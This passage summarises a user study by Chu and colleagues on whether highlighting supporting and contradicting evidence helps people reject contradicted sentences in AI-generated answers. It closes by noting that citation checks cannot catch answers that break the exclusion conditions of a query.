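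Chu and colleagues also tested whether such labels help people. Thirty participants read answers next to their sources and decided whether to include each sentence unchanged. Some sentences had only supporting evidence. Others also had evidence against them, and participants were supposed to reject those. Human annotators made the highlights instead of the model, so the highlights were as accurate as the researchers could make them.

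| What participants saw | Contradicted sentences they rejected |
|---|---|
| Sources without highlights | 27.9% |
| Supporting sentences highlighted | 23.4% |
| Supporting and contradicting sentences highlighted | 51.9% |

Highlighting only the supporting evidence did not help. It may have made people less careful, although the difference from no highlights could be due to chance. Showing both supporting and contradicting evidence nearly doubled the rejections, but participants still accepted almost half of the contradicted sentences. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because the sentences also had support, which a reader could find more convincing than the evidence against them.

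Even perfect labels of this kind would miss the most important error for an exclusion query, which is including something the question excluded. If the answer to the tulip question includes "Tulips grow in the Netherlands" and cites a passage about Dutch tulips, the passage fully supports the sentence, so the label would be "supporting" and every citation check described here would pass it. To catch the mistake, a checker has to compare the answer with both its sources and the conditions in the question.
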